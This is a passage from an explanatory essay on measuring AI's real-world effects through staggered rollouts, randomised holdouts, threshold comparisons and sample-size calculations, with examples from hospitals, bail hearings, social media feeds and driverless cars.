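In period 5 of the table, every group has a death rate of 7%. The model gives 7 = 10 + θ₅ + α, so the period effect (θ₅) and the AI's effect (α) add up to −3. The data don't show how much of that total comes from each, so the AI may still lower the death rate by 1 percentage point or may have stopped helping altogether.

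Someone who assumes that the AI's effect is the same in every period can carry over the 1 point from periods 2 to 4. But with that assumption, a hospital can't check whether the AI still helps, which it would want to know. Without an assumption like this, the limit that Callaway and Tsyawo describe applies, and they recommend dropping all the periods after the last group has switched. Their method can handle some cases where trends are not parallel, but it also excludes those periods.

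Weaker assumptions give a range instead of a single number. The untreated death rate fell by half a point in each earlier period. If we assume, for example, that it fell by between 0 and 1 point in period 5, it would have been between 7.5% and 8.5%, and the AI's effect would be between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Callaway describes a similar approach for cases where trends may not be parallel, which uses the size of past departures to judge how large later ones could be. The range depends on the assumed limits, and a breakthrough drug could easily push the untreated death rate outside them.

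Trials often run well past the last switch. In the Wisconsin trial, nobody was still waiting for the AI after week 13, so the second half had no comparison group. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports that the benefits lasted throughout. The later surveys can show that burnout stayed low, but not how high it would have been by then without the AI.

The AI may also change during those weeks. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor could update the note-taking tool without notice, so nobody could guarantee that it worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2. The trial's monitoring system checked for sudden changes by comparing clinicians who had the AI with those still waiting. Afshar and colleagues explain that when only one group was left, the system compared that group with its own recent past instead.

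The cancer trial went even longer without a comparison group. All the clinics had the prompts by week 17, and the researchers followed them until week 40. Manz and colleagues describe the effect as sustained because conversations were still nearly four times as common as before the rollout. They may be right, but no clinic was left without the prompts to show how often oncologists would otherwise have had these conversations, and the follow-up ran into April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting cancer care.

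### When the effect grows with experience

So far, the AI's effect in the table has been 1 point everywhere. But the effect may grow as clinicians learn which alerts to trust, and the standard model's estimate can then be badly wrong.

Suppose the AI lowers a group's death rate by 1 point in its first period of use, 2 points in the second, 3 in the third and 4 in the fourth. Group B switches at the start of period 3, and its rate falls from 9.5% to 8%, a drop of 1.5 points. The rate in group C, which is still waiting, drops by 0.5 points. The difference is 1 point, which is the correct effect for group B's first period. But suppose an analyst instead uses group A as the control, reasoning that nothing changed there because it had the AI in both periods. Group A's rate falls from 8.5% to 7%, also a drop of 1.5 points, so the AI appears to do nothing for group B. This happens because group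 A's benefit from the AI also grew by 1 point between the two periods.

Callaway notes that economists sometimes call these "forbidden comparisons". An analyst can make them without meaning to, because the standard model mixes them in with the good ones. Fitted to all five periods by ordinary least squares, it gives an effect of only 0.5 points. The true effect is never less than 1 point in any cell with the AI, and it averages 2. The reason is that the model in effect weights the first-period benefit by 1, the second by 0.3, the third by −0.1 and the fourth by −0.2:

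(1 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) − (0.1 × 3) − (0.2 × 4) = 0.5.

The more the AI helps experienced users, the worse it looks.

The remedy is to estimate the effect separately for each group in each period, using only groups that are still waiting as controls, and then average the results. In the table, this gives the correct effects: 1, 2 and 3 points for group A in periods 2 to 4, 1 and 2 points for group B, and 1 point for group C. Several newer methods work this way. In Callaway's example, on minimum wages and teenage employment, the old and new methods did not give radically different answers, so the error is sometimes modest. But nobody can know that in advance, and the better method takes little extra work.

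Even the better method can't estimate the 4 points that group A gains in period 5, because every group has switched by then. A stepped-wedge rollout can properly evaluate the effects of experience with the AI only up to the time between the first switch and the last. If that is nine months, the trial can't measure what the AI does for clinicians who have used it for two years.

Effects can change this much. Bravata, Perkins and colleagues trialled a programme in US veterans' hospitals to test more stroke patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep (*Quality Improvement Intervention to Increase Sleep Apnea Diagnostic Testing After Stroke*, 2025). The programme involved no AI, but it also required staff to learn a new way of working. At one hospital, the share of patients tested rose from 9% in the first seven months to 31% in the next seven and 50%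 (8 of 16 patients) in the seven after that. But in Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the effect of the note-taking AI varied over time.

### Two trials due to report

The VITAL-MD trial in Korea has the same design as the worked table. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how four hospitals switched to the AI one at a time over five periods of 2.4 months, between April 2025 and March 2026. The AI, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours, and replaces the simpler warning scores the hospitals used before. The main outcome is how many patients have a cardiac arrest on the ward. Results should appear in 2027.

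The main analysis covers only patients whose risk score crosses the alert threshold at least once. To find the same kind of patient in both phases, the researchers also had the AI calculate scores before the switch, but hid them from the clinicians. Otherwise, they would have had to compare patients flagged by the AI with patients flagged by the older scores, and the two groups could have quite different risks.

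The trial will probably detect a benefit only if the AI greatly reduces cardiac arrests. Kim and colleagues planned for a 40% reduction, from 6.7% of these patients to 4%, which the trial has an 80% chance of detecting. If the true reduction is 20%, the chance is less than one in three by my rough calculation. The planned model also has a single term for the AI's effect, so it could underestimate a benefit that grows with practice.

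By mid-January 2026, all four hospitals had switched. Even the safety checks didn't use hospitals still waiting to switch as a comparison. At three of the switches, an independent board compared the cardiac arrest rate with the rate at the same time of year in earlier years, and a rise of more than 50% would have triggered a review. That threshold could catch a very large increase, but it would miss one of 20%.

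The LuAna trial in Brazil tests an AI that helps general practitioners and other non-specialists read chest X-rays. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for nine cities to switch to the AI at monthly intervals between January and September 2026, with results by January 2027. Unlike the Wisconsin vendor, the researchers froze the AI for the whole trial, so an update can't explain any change in its effect.

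After a city switches in LuAna, doctors still record their own reading of each X-ray before they see the AI's answer, and can then revise it. The researchers therefore have an unaided human reading of every image, even after the last city has switched. Other rollouts could copy this, but it isn't a perfect substitute for a group without the AI, because doctors who know that help is coming may look less carefully, and their skill may decline. It also works only for judgements that a person can record before seeing the AI's. LuAna checks the doctors' readings against those of specialist radiologists, but this comparison can't show how the AI affects patients' later health.

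### Leaving some sites untreated

The simplest way to keep a comparison group is to leave some sites out of the rollout. If the network in the worked table had a fifth group that never switched, that group's death rate in period 5 would be 8%. The rate in the other groups would be 7%, so the AI's effect would be 1 percentage point. The network could repeat this comparison for as long as the fifth group stayed without the AI, and could also measure the effect of group A's long experience with it.

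The veterans' sleep apnoea trial did this on a large scale. Six hospitals started the programme in random order, two at a time, while 30 others carried on with usual care throughout. Bravata and colleagues matched each of the six with five of the 30, based on number of stroke patients and how often the hospital already tested for sleep apnoea. The last of the six started in April 2022 and the trial continued until January 2024, so an ordinary stepped wedge would have had no comparison group for those 21 months.

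Testing within 30 days rose from 2.1% of patients to 29.1% during the active phase. In the 30 other hospitals it stayed between 0.7% and 2.2% in every period. The trial ran through the pandemic and an international recall of breathing machines used to treat sleep apnoea, either of which could have changed how often doctors tested. The 30 hospitals went through both, so they show roughly what would have happened without the programme. Four of the six hospitals also had a follow-up period after the active phase, when the testing rate fell back to 11.7%. By comparing them with the untreated hospitals, the researchers could tell that the programme's effect was fading and that the drop was not part of a general decline in testing.

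However, the 30 hospitals were not chosen at random. Bravata and colleagues invited the ten hospitals with the most stroke patients, and six agreed. Hospitals that volunteer may be more eager to improve than others. Such a difference hardly matters when testing goes from 2% to 29%, but it could matter a lot for an AI that lowers a death rate by 1 point. A network that controls its own rollout can avoid this problem by choosing the untreated sites at random from the same list as the treated ones.

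Untreated hospitals also reduce the problem of deskilling, because their staff have never relied on the AI. But it is hard to keep them untreated. A hospital left out of one company's rollout may buy a similar AI from another, and few hospitals will agree to wait for years once all the others have switched. A network that can't keep whole hospitals off the AI can instead withhold it from a small random share of patients.

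## What does a randomised holdout measure after everyone else has switched?

Keeping a randomised holdout takes staff and money, because people have to go on handling a small share of cases without the AI. But a hospital's own records are a poor substitute, because the AI helped to bring about the patient outcomes that would be used to judge it. This is true even after a few years, when the records cover every prediction the AI made and what happened to each patient afterwards.

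### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to predict which patients will return as emergencies within 30 days of going home. The score flags 1,000 patients and puts their risk at 40%. Nurses give all of them an early follow-up appointment, which halves the risk, so 200 return instead of 400. The score was exactly right about what would have happened without the appointments, but it appears to have predicted twice as many returns as there were.

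Researchers call it performativity when a prediction changes what people do and so changes the outcome it predicted. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study a readmission score that has this effect. One standard measure of its accuracy is the share of flagged patients who return, and they explain that this share comes out too low when clinicians treat the patients it flags. More effective treatment lowers the share further, which makes the score look less accurate.

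If the hospital retrains the score on these records, the new version puts the same patients' risk at 20%. If the hospital offers appointments only above 30%, they stop getting them, and once again 400 in every 1,000 return. The next retraining then flags these patients again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performativity, lists both the underestimated risk and this kind of oscillation among the known dangers.

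*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in the case of a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous high-blood-pressure condition of pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin lowers their risk. A score refitted to the resulting data could seriously underestimate the risk of the women who most need the drug.

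Retraining can also produce a score that passes every check but leads to too little treatment. In another of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' examples, a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% prompts a milder treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The score is then perfectly accurate, but the patient's risk is three times what it would have been with full treatment.

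A prediction can even come true because acting on it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. It reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest, which means patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours do so with treatment and 25% without. Everyone got radiotherapy before the centre used the model, so survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 25%, while survival among the others stays at 60%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because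 the centre has stopped treating the patients who would have benefited.

But if the centre had previously treated nobody, the same improvement in separation would mean, in van Amsterdam and colleagues' simple setting, that the model had helped. They also show that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, since it can't have changed anything. So the accuracy figures that a hospital would naturally monitor don't show whether its patients are better off.

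### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions make the outcome impossible to observe. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose an AI approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants and 4% of them default. The lender's records would be the same whether 5% of the other 2,000 would have defaulted, in which case the AI turned away 1,900 good customers, or 60% would have, in which case it prevented 1,200 defaults.

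In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to demand cash bail from people who had been arrested or to release them on a signature. In a random subset of hearings, the judge also saw a recommendation based on a risk score. If the judge demanded cash, nobody learned how that person would have behaved after release on a signature. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a partial solution based on the trial.

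Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two sets of decisions anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge holds 1,000 hearings with the recommendation and 1,000 without it. About the same unknown number of people in each group, B, would stay out of trouble if released on a signature, because chance decided who went into which group. The judge releases 560 of these people without the recommendation and 535 with it, so the number who face bail unnecessarily rises from B − 560 to B − 535. The recommendation therefore leads to about 25 more unnecessary demands for bail, whatever B is. The court can directly count the other kind of mistake, releasing someone who then gets into trouble.

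In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also concluded that the score would have done worse than the judge if used alone, mainly because it would have led to unnecessary bail requirements. A court that had shown the judge a recommendation at every hearing could not have compared the judge's decisions with and without recommendations.

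Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that studying patients whom the AI scored but nobody treated is not enough to replace a holdout. Patients usually go untreated for a reason. Suppose nurses skip the follow-up appointment for 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients because a relative at home is looking after them. If 25% of these 200 return, the hospital will conclude that the untreated risk is 25%, when it is 40% for flagged patients as a whole. If the nurses had instead skipped patients who were too ill to travel, the hospital would overestimate the risk. Statisticians can adjust for reasons that appear in the records, but a nurse's impression of a patient's relative often isn't recorded. And if the AI books appointments automatically, there are no untreated patients to study.

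A better substitute is to compare patients just above the treatment threshold with patients just below it, as *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes. With a threshold of 15%, patients with predicted risks of 14.9% and 15.1% are nearly identical, but only the second group gets treatment. Changes to the threshold add further comparisons, because a patient at 12% gets treatment while the threshold is 10% but not once it rises to 15%. The method fails if clinicians can adjust the inputs to move a patient above the threshold. It also shows only whether treatment helps borderline patients, not how patients at 40% would do untreated or whom clinicians would have treated without the score.

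Hospitals can at least test whether predictions are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a procedure that intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. Hospitals can repeat it as conditions change. A "yes" is a good reason to distrust the records, but it doesn't supply the missing outcomes.

### How a holdout works

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose giving a random group of women no pre-eclampsia score at the first scan, so their doctors decide about aspirin as they would if the score didn't exist. The next version is trained only on these women's records, and a new random group then replaces them. Going without the score puts the women in the holdout at somewhat higher risk, but retraining on everyone else's records would make the score wrong for the whole population.

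The same group can show whether the AI improves outcomes. In the readmission example, the hospital could calculate the score for holdout patients and hide it from their clinicians, as the Korean cardiac arrest trial did before each hospital switched. Suppose clinicians working without the score book early appointments for two in five of the patients it would have flagged. Then 32% of these patients are readmitted, compared with 20% when clinicians use the score, so the score's effect is 12 percentage points. The 20-point gap between the predicted 40% and the actual 20% overstates this effect because it includes the benefit of appointments that clinicians would have booked anyway.

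The hospital has to decide whether to randomise patients, doctors or whole sites. Randomising patients gives the most precise comparison, since the same doctors treat both groups in the same months. But a doctor who uses the AI for 99 of every 100 patients may have lost some unaided skill, like the Polish endoscopists, or may apply what they learned from the AI to the hundredth patient. In their analysis of the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that recommendations in earlier hearings didn't influence the judge in later ones, and they looked only at first arrests to make this more believable.

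If the hospital randomises doctors instead, those without the AI keep up their skill at working unaided. The result then depends partly on which doctors they are, and the hospital must make sure that nobody steers difficult patients towards or away from them. Randomising whole hospitals also captures effects on things patients share, such as beds and waiting lists, but few networks have enough hospitals for chance differences between them to average out.

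Keeping the human service competent is probably the hardest part of running a holdout. In a network with 100,000 patients a year, a 1% holdout has 1,000 patients. If 500 doctors share them, each treats only two a year without AI, too few to maintain their skills. If five doctors take 200 each, they keep their skills, but the comparison depends heavily on those five. One compromise is to have about 20 doctors each spend several months working without AI, retraining them at the start and excluding their first weeks from the analysis. They also need current drugs and guidelines, and ordinary software.

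Whether a hospital should rotate patients through the holdout depends on which effect it wants to measure. Suppose an AI manages blood pressure medication. Patients who have had the AI for years average 130, and patients who have always been in the holdout average 140. Patients who moved from the AI to the holdout last month average 132, because most of the benefit of their earlier care remains. A permanent holdout measures the AI's accumulated effect over the years, which is 10 points. A holdout with new members every month measures what the AI adds that month for patients who have already benefited from it, which is 2 points.

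Google has used both kinds of group together. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes showing the same altered search ads to two groups of browsers. One group stayed the same, and the other was made up of new browsers each day, drawn from those that normally saw the standard ads. Both groups saw the same thing on any given day, so a difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had seen before. The hospital could likewise compare its permanent holdout with patients who have just joined. Neither group has the AI now, so the difference of 8 points (140 − 132) is the lasting effect of earlier AI care.

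### Cases that get the AI anyway

Some holdout patients will end up with the AI, because a doctor insists on it or an emergency leaves no time for anything else. Suppose this happens to the sickest 200 of 1,000 holdout patients, and 40% of them (80) return to hospital. The other 800 are treated without the AI, and 27.5% of them (220) return, so the holdout's overall return rate is 30%. In a similar group of 1,000 patients who all have the AI, 40% of the sickest 200 (80) and 15% of the other 800 (120) return, which makes the overall rate 20%.

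The safer analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including the 200 who weren't really held out. Statisticians call this intention to treat. It gives 30 − 20 = 10 points, the effect of the holdout policy as the hospital ran it. Dropping the 200 would compare 27.5% with 20% and give an effect of 7.5 points, but that comparison would be unfair because the AI group would still include its very sick patients.

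To estimate the effect of the AI itself, the hospital can divide the 10-point difference by the share of the holdout that went without it, which gives 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 points. This is the correct effect for the other 800 patients (27.5 − 15). The calculation assumes that being in the holdout affects patients only through whether they get the AI. It can't estimate the effect on the very sick patients, because all of them had the AI in both groups.

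The music service Pandora used a more general version of this method, called instrumental variables, in an experiment on how many ads listeners would put up with. According to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Pandora scheduled four times as many ads per hour for its heaviest group as for its lightest. The heaviest group heard only 84% more than the lightest, partly because Pandora hadn't sold enough ads and the experiment covered only its mobile app. City listeners might hear more ads and, for unrelated reasons, listen less, so Goli and colleagues used only the differences between the randomly assigned groups.

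### Holdouts at technology companies

The longest-running holdouts that companies have publicly described are on online platforms. Most test adverts or the ranking of posts rather than an AI that took over people's work, but they show what happens when a company keeps a comparison group for years.

Twitter's holdout is the closest to the situation here. When the company began using machine learning to choose and order the posts on users' home pages in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users on the new feed to measure how much more often the new feed showed people posts from particular politicians. In six of seven countries, it boosted the main right-wing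 party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, for example, the Conservatives' posts reached 167% more people than on the old feed and the Liberals' 43% more. Without the holdout, Twitter could have counted how many people saw each party's posts in 2020, but not how many would have seen them without the algorithm.

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no ads in the main feed to a random 0.5% of its users. A function of each new user's ID number permanently assigns them to a group, so nobody can choose. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered 53,083 people in 13 countries money to give up Facebook for a month. The median price was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference well within chance. The study would probably have detected a gap of $3.18.

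In Pandora's experiment, which covered almost 35 million listeners for 21 months, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, by which time it was about three times what a one-month experiment would have found. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which reports a second Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, also found that the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise. Goli and colleagues then tried to recover the results of the first experiment from ordinary records. They estimated from those records that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them.

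An effect can also change direction over time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its filters against low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had ended the experiment after a month, it would have concluded that the filters reduced activity.

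Such reversals seem to be rare. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, most of whom did not see reversals as a common problem. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. But two months is short by Pandora's standards, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that systematic public evidence is scarce because companies run few long experiments. Companies reserve long holdouts mainly for their most important changes, since keeping an old version of a product working takes a lot of engineering.

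*SQR* (2018), a guide to introducing new features through online experiments, says that most companies' long-term holdouts end without anyone having learned anything, and advises starting one only with a clear objective. A hospital should therefore decide in advance what it will compare and what result would change its plans. Google did act on its long-term studies, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

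The product also keeps changing during a long holdout. Twitter used its holdout to improve the new feed, so the 2020 comparison tested a different algorithm from the one launched in 2016. Sigerson and colleagues note that such an experiment measures the effect of a sequence of versions. A hospital can measure how the current version performs by comparing this year's new patients with and without the AI, but for patients who have been in the holdout for five years, the difference reflects every version used since they joined.

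### One more automated car

A holdout accurately measures the AI's effect only if the AI doesn't affect the people in the holdout. This condition can fail badly in road traffic. Suppose 99% of a country's cars drive themselves and a random 1% still have human drivers. The human-driven cars have 2.5 crashes per million kilometres and the automated ones have 1.5, so automation appears to prevent 1 crash per million kilometres.

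But the human drivers are sharing the road with automated cars that brake early and keep their distance. Before automation, when every car had a human driver, the rate was 4. Suppose nothing else about the roads has changed since. Then automating them has prevented 2.5 crashes per million kilometres, and the holdout shows less than half of that:

4 − 1.5 = (4 − 2.5) + (2.5 − 1.5).

The first term on the right is the benefit that human drivers get from the automated cars around them, and the second is the benefit of switching one more car. The holdout measures only the second, so it could also miss a harm. For example, if cautious automated cars cause queues that lengthen every commute from 30 minutes to 36, human-driven cars are delayed equally and the holdout shows no difference in journey times.

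Statisticians call it interference when an AI changes outcomes even for cases it doesn't handle. Twitter's holdout has this problem because users on the old feed still see posts that others found through the new one. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures would understate the algorithm's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their result applies to one person who stops seeing Facebook ads while everyone else still sees them. If Facebook dropped ads for everybody, the products on sale and their prices could also change.

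In hospitals, interference between the two groups can bias the comparison in either direction. If the AI gets its patients home sooner, it frees beds for holdout patients, who then do better than they would in a hospital without AI, so the comparison understates the benefit. If the AI's patients get the last intensive care bed because the AI requests it sooner, holdout patients do worse, and the comparison overstates the benefit. The problem is probably small for an AI that only reads X-rays, unless faster reading shortens the queue for everyone.

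To measure the full effect, researchers would have to randomise whole areas to different levels of adoption, and then randomise cars within each area. Suppose they assigned some towns to have no automated cars, some to have 50% and some to have 99%, and recorded these crash rates per million kilometres:

| Share of cars automated | Human-driven cars | Automated cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
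| 0% | 4.0 | none | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Comparing the two kinds of car in the same town gives the effect of switching one more car, which is 1 fewer crash per million kilometres at both levels. The column for human-driven cars shows how other people's switching affects those who still drive, whose crash rate falls from 4.0 to 2.5. The last column shows that automating the roads prevents 2.5 crashes per million kilometres. The middle row is useful because crashes may not fall steadily. They could rise at first if human drivers reacted badly to a half-and-half mixture.

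The design needs many towns with little traffic between them, since commuters from towns without automation would otherwise spend part of the day in towns that have it. It also misses anything that changes nationwide, such as insurance prices or the design of new cars. Once every town has automated its roads, researchers could get the towns at 0% automation that the design needs only by removing the automated cars.

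### Taking an established service away

Researchers can create a holdout late by randomly withdrawing a service that everyone already has. Hospitals in Melbourne have done this with the weekend services that physiotherapists, social workers and other "allied health" staff provided on ordinary medical and surgical wards. *Study protocol for two randomized controlled trials* explains that these services were routine and fairly expensive, but there was little evidence that they helped.

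Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*, report two stepped-wedge trials on 12 wards in two hospitals. The first was a rollout in reverse, in which each hospital stopped the weekend service on one ward a month, in random order, until no ward had it. In the second, the hospitals introduced a redesigned weekend service on the same wards in the same gradual way. Sheikh (2017), in *Decommissioning care*, calls this the first published example of removing and reinstating a service by this method.

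Staff could still see a patient at the weekend if the case met safety criteria that local clinicians had agreed beforehand, for instance after a fall. They approved only 28 such exceptions among the more than 27,000 patients in the two trials. Haines and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, so patients who got an exception still counted as part of the group without the service.

The two trials had opposite results for how long patients stayed in hospital. In the first, patients stayed 1.3 days longer without the weekend service (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.8). In the second, they stayed 1.6 days less without it (1.1 to 2.0). In both trials, stays were longer under whichever arrangement was new to the ward, which suggests that the change itself was disruptive. When Haines and colleagues excluded each ward's first month after the withdrawal, the first trial's estimate fell from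 1.3 days to 0.3. They discuss several explanations for the opposite results, including differences between the two services and in the mix of patients.

That month matters for anyone planning to withdraw an AI. Staff who have just lost it are out of practice, and the ward still has routines built around it, so results from the first weeks are weak evidence of how a settled human service would perform. The hospital should retrain staff before the withdrawal and leave the AI off long enough to have usable results after discarding the early ones. Even then, the comparison is with staff who once relied on the AI rather than staff who never had it.

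Withdrawing an AI would also be harder than withdrawing weekend physiotherapy. On the Melbourne wards, nurses could take over some tasks and others could wait until Monday, but a hospital that has dismissed the people who used to do the AI's work has nobody to replace it. Even in Melbourne, local opposition stopped the researchers from including a third hospital as planned. A hospital that keeps a small holdout from the start never has to take the AI away from anyone who is used to it.

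## How large must a holdout be, and how much harm does it cost?

A holdout should be no larger than its purpose requires, because everyone in it goes without the AI. But if it is too small, people go without the AI and nobody learns whether it helps. The right size depends on what the holdout is for, because proving that an AI prevents illness can take many more patients than retraining it.

### Detecting a difference in rare events

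In our earlier example, AI drives nearly all the cars in a country and a random few still have human drivers. Let h be the human drivers' rate of serious crashes per million miles, and let d be how much lower the AI's rate is. We want to know how many million miles, n, the human drivers must cover before the difference becomes clear.

They will have h × n crashes on average. If crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here √(hn). Dividing by n gives the standard error of the human crash rate, √(h/n). The AI drives so many miles that we can ignore the standard error of its crash rate.

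By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, bad luck would push the measured one below the line half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8 × √(h/n) and solving for n gives

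n = 7.84 × h / d²,

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

Bosomprah (2013), in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, gives the usual formula for two groups of equal size, which has the sum of the two groups' rates in place of h. When the AI is only slightly better than people, the two rates are nearly the same, so a very large AI group cuts the miles humans must drive by almost half, but never by more than half. For groups of unequal size, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* multiplies the sample by 1 + 1/r, where r is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller. This factor is 2 for equal groups, 1.1 if the AI group is ten times as large and 1.01 if it is a hundred times as large. Beyond that point, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdout, so more data on the AI hardly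 helps.

The people in the holdout have d more crashes per million miles than they would have had with the AI. The expected extra harm is therefore

n × d = 7.84 × h / d.

If the AI's advantage doubles, each holdout mile causes twice as much harm, but the holdout needs only a quarter of the miles, so the total harm halves. The total depends only on d/h, the share of crashes that the AI prevents. If the AI prevents half of them, the holdout causes 7.84 ÷ 0.5, or about 16, extra crashes. If crashes are rarer but the AI still prevents half, the holdout needs more miles but causes the same number of extra crashes.

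### Serious crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes crash rates that we can put into these formulas. Up to March 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 in its benchmark for human drivers, which comes from police records of the same areas. Waymo has no randomised holdout, so the calculation only illustrates how large one would have to be.

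With h = 0.23 and d = 0.22, the holdout needs 7.84 × 0.23 ÷ 0.22² ≈ 37 million miles, and the expected harm is 37 × 0.22 ≈ 8 extra crashes. The table shows how both figures grow if the AI's advantage is smaller:

| Share of crashes the AI prevents | Holdout miles (millions) | Crashes in the holdout | Extra crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (Waymo's rates) | 37 | 9 | 8 |
| 50% | 136 | 31 | 16 |
| 20% | 852 | 196 | 39 |
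| 10% | 3,409 | 784 | 78 |

Detecting that an AI is only 10% better takes about 3.4 billion holdout miles, more than 12 times the 271 million that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. One company could hardly run such a holdout today. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if AI took over all of that driving, the holdout would be about 0.1% of a year's traffic.

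These inputs change. In the figures up to June 2026, the human benchmark fell to 0.21 while the AI's rate stayed at 0.01. At those rates, the holdout would need 41 million miles, but there would still be about 8 extra crashes.

### When the numbers are small

The formula is only a rough guide with so few expected crashes, because it assumes the count follows a bell curve. For a Poisson count that averages 10, a probability taken from the bell curve can be wrong by up to 8.2 percentage points (Cundill and Alexander, 2015, *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*). The holdout in the first row of the table has fewer than 10 expected crashes.

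In this case the formula overestimates the miles needed. If human drivers were as safe as the AI, they would average 0.37 crashes in 37 million miles, and the chance of three or more would be under 1%. At a rate of 0.23 crashes per million miles, that chance is 99%, so the holdout's power would be well above the intended 80%. Exact Poisson probabilities suggest that 13 million miles and about three extra crashes would be enough.

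Planning for so few would be unwise, because the AI's own rate is uncertain. Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark up to March, a 94% reduction, so its cars must have had about three. With only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.04.

A holdout can also be large enough to show that the AI is better but too small to show by how much. In 37 million miles, drivers with a true rate of 0.23 crashes per million miles could easily have as few as 3 crashes or as many as 15. An evaluator would estimate their rate at 0.08 if they had 3 crashes and 0.40 if they had 15.

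Bosomprah stresses that a trial's power depends on the number of events, such as crashes or infections, and not on the number of participants. In his example, a malaria vaccine trial with 1,840 children has 90% power to detect a vaccine that prevents 30% of cases. If malaria turns out to be half as common as expected at every site, the power falls to 63% with the same number of children. An organisation that isn't sure of the human event rate can run the holdout until a planned number of events has occurred, instead of until a planned date.

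### Hospital deaths

An AI that prevents 96% of bad outcomes is unusual. In the hospital network with 100,000 patients a year, suppose that 10% would die without the AI and 9% die with it. Each patient either dies or survives, so the variance is h × (1 − h) instead of h, and the holdout needs

7.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 7,100 patients.

About 71 of them who would have lived with the AI would die without it. A 1% holdout would take seven years to reach that size. After one year, it would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the benefit.

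Seventy-one deaths would be a serious harm, but that estimate is based on the AI being better. In the scenario with the new drug, the death rate is 8.5% under clinicians and 9.0% under the AI. Detecting that difference would take about 24,000 holdout patients, and about 122 fewer of them would die than under the AI. Before the holdout begins, the network doesn't know whether the AI is better or worse.

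The formula also treats patients as independent, which may be badly wrong if a few doctors treat the whole holdout. Suppose death rates among different doctors' patients vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 20 randomly chosen doctors, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 2 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.45 points, however many patients each doctor treats. Detecting a difference of 1 point requires a standard error of no more than 1 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.36 points, so the network would need at least 32 doctors. Comparing the same doctors with and without the AI would remove much of this problem.

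### A holdout for retraining

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want a holdout for retraining a risk score, and they look for the size with the lowest total cost:

total cost = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n).

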